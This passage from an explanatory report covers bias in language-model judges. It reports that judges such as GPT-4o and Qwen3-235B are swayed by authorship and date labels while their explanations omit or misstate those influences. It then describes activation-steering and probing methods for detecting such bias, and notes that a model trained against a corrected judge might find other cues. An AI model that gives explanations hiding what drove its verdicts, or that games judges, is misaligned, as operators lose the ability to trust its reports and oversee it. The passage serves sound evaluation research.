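Two studies suggest that reading a judge's explanations rarely reveals its bias. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with invented labels for who wrote each text or when. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, but 42% when the labels were swapped. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its explanations. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

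A judge can reasonably give some preference to a recent answer to a factual question, since one from 1950 may be out of date, but it could include that reason in its explanation. A label that shifted choices by 30 percentage points must have decided the verdict in at least 30% of pairs, so explanations that disclosed the label's influence would have mentioned it about that often.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. Most judges still mentioned the labels rarely or never, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B often did so on factual questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B. The shift is how much its rate of choosing the first text changed, in percentage points, when the labels were swapped. A minus sign means it preferred the second label named.

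| Labels | Factual: shift | Factual: mentions | Stories: shift | Stories: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent or old text | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Older or younger author | 17 | 0% | 20 | 0% |
| Black or white author | −3 | 46% | 5 | 4% |

Qwen's explanations were a poor guide to what influenced its choices. It never mentioned the author's age, which affected its choices, but often mentioned the author's race, which had little effect. An operator who relied on these explanations would have investigated the wrong bias. Labels describing authors as educated or uneducated shifted its choices between stories by 74 points, but it mentioned them in only 13% of explanations.

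The judges wrote only a brief reason for each verdict, so a longer record of their reasoning might reveal more. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the full record often showed a judge reaching one conclusion and then adopting the expert's, but the researchers still classified the failures by comparing each record with one from a run without the cue. Swapping or removing a suspected cue and judging again is a more direct test than reading an explanation and needs no special access to the model, but someone has to suspect the cue first.

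### Changing the judge's internal state

An operator with access to a model's internals can look for bias there. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces an activation, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far. Xu and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to being swayed:

1. They ran a judge on the same answer with and without a cue, and recorded the activations at the last token of the input, just before the judge gave its score.
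2. They kept the cases in which the cue had moved the score substantially, using a threshold of two points on the ten-point scale.
3. For each case, they subtracted the activation without the cue from the activation with it.
4. They summarized these differences as a single direction, v, for each type of cue. They also estimated v by training a classifier to separate ordinary activations from strongly affected ones.

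The two kinds of estimate pointed in broadly similar directions, which suggests that the pattern isn't just a product of one method. To test whether it influences the score, the researchers changed the activation h at one layer and let the judge continue as normal:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the judge treat a clean answer as if it carried the cue, and a negative α should undo a cue that is present. Both worked for the three unfavorable cues tested. A random direction of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect of the cue's own direction. A different cue's direction had less than half the effect of the right one, but at least 2.8 times that of a random direction. The cues therefore seem to share part of their internal pattern, but not enough for one correction to work for all of them.

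The same directions can help predict which verdicts will go wrong. The researchers measured how far each activation lay along the bias directions at every layer, then trained a simple logistic regression on six benchmarks to predict whether an unfavorable cue would lower the score by at least one point. On three other benchmarks, it reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

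An AUROC of 0.82 means catching about half of the degraded verdicts, and 0.63 means catching about a fifth, if both predictors' scores follow normal curves of equal spread and each wrongly flags 10% of sound verdicts. The method could therefore help an operator decide which verdicts to review, but it would miss too many degraded ones to certify the rest as sound. The comparison somewhat favors the activations, because the text reader wasn't trained on this judge's behavior. A more complex predictor did better than the simple one on familiar benchmarks (0.93) but worse on new ones (0.75), apparently because it had learned details specific to the training data.

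Detecting an unfavorable cue was much easier, with an AUROC of about 0.97, than predicting whether the cue would change the judge's score. The same gap between recognizing a tactic and resisting it is a focus of the shared-weakness view.

The method requires examples of each cue in advance and access to activations, which companies generally don't offer for their proprietary models. The internal experiments cover only three open-weight judges with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues present the intervention as a test of what drives the scores, not as a finished remedy, and they don't claim that v is the only route by which a cue can affect a judge. A model trained against a corrected judge might find cues that work by another route.

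The steering experiments and the predictor both concern cues that lower scores unfairly, such as a note that earlier reviewers disliked an answer. The main risk for a manipulation screen is the opposite, a favorable cue that makes a bad response look acceptable. Xu and colleagues found that favorable and unfavorable cues ranked differently in strength, so a correction for one kind may not work for the other.

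Like neutral rewriting, subtracting a direction can also remove information that the screen needs. If the judge uses some of the same information to register an authoritative manner and to recognize a false claim to authority, removing it would make false claims harder to detect. An operator would have to check that the correction does not lower d′ for manipulation, using labeled examples of both real and invented authority.
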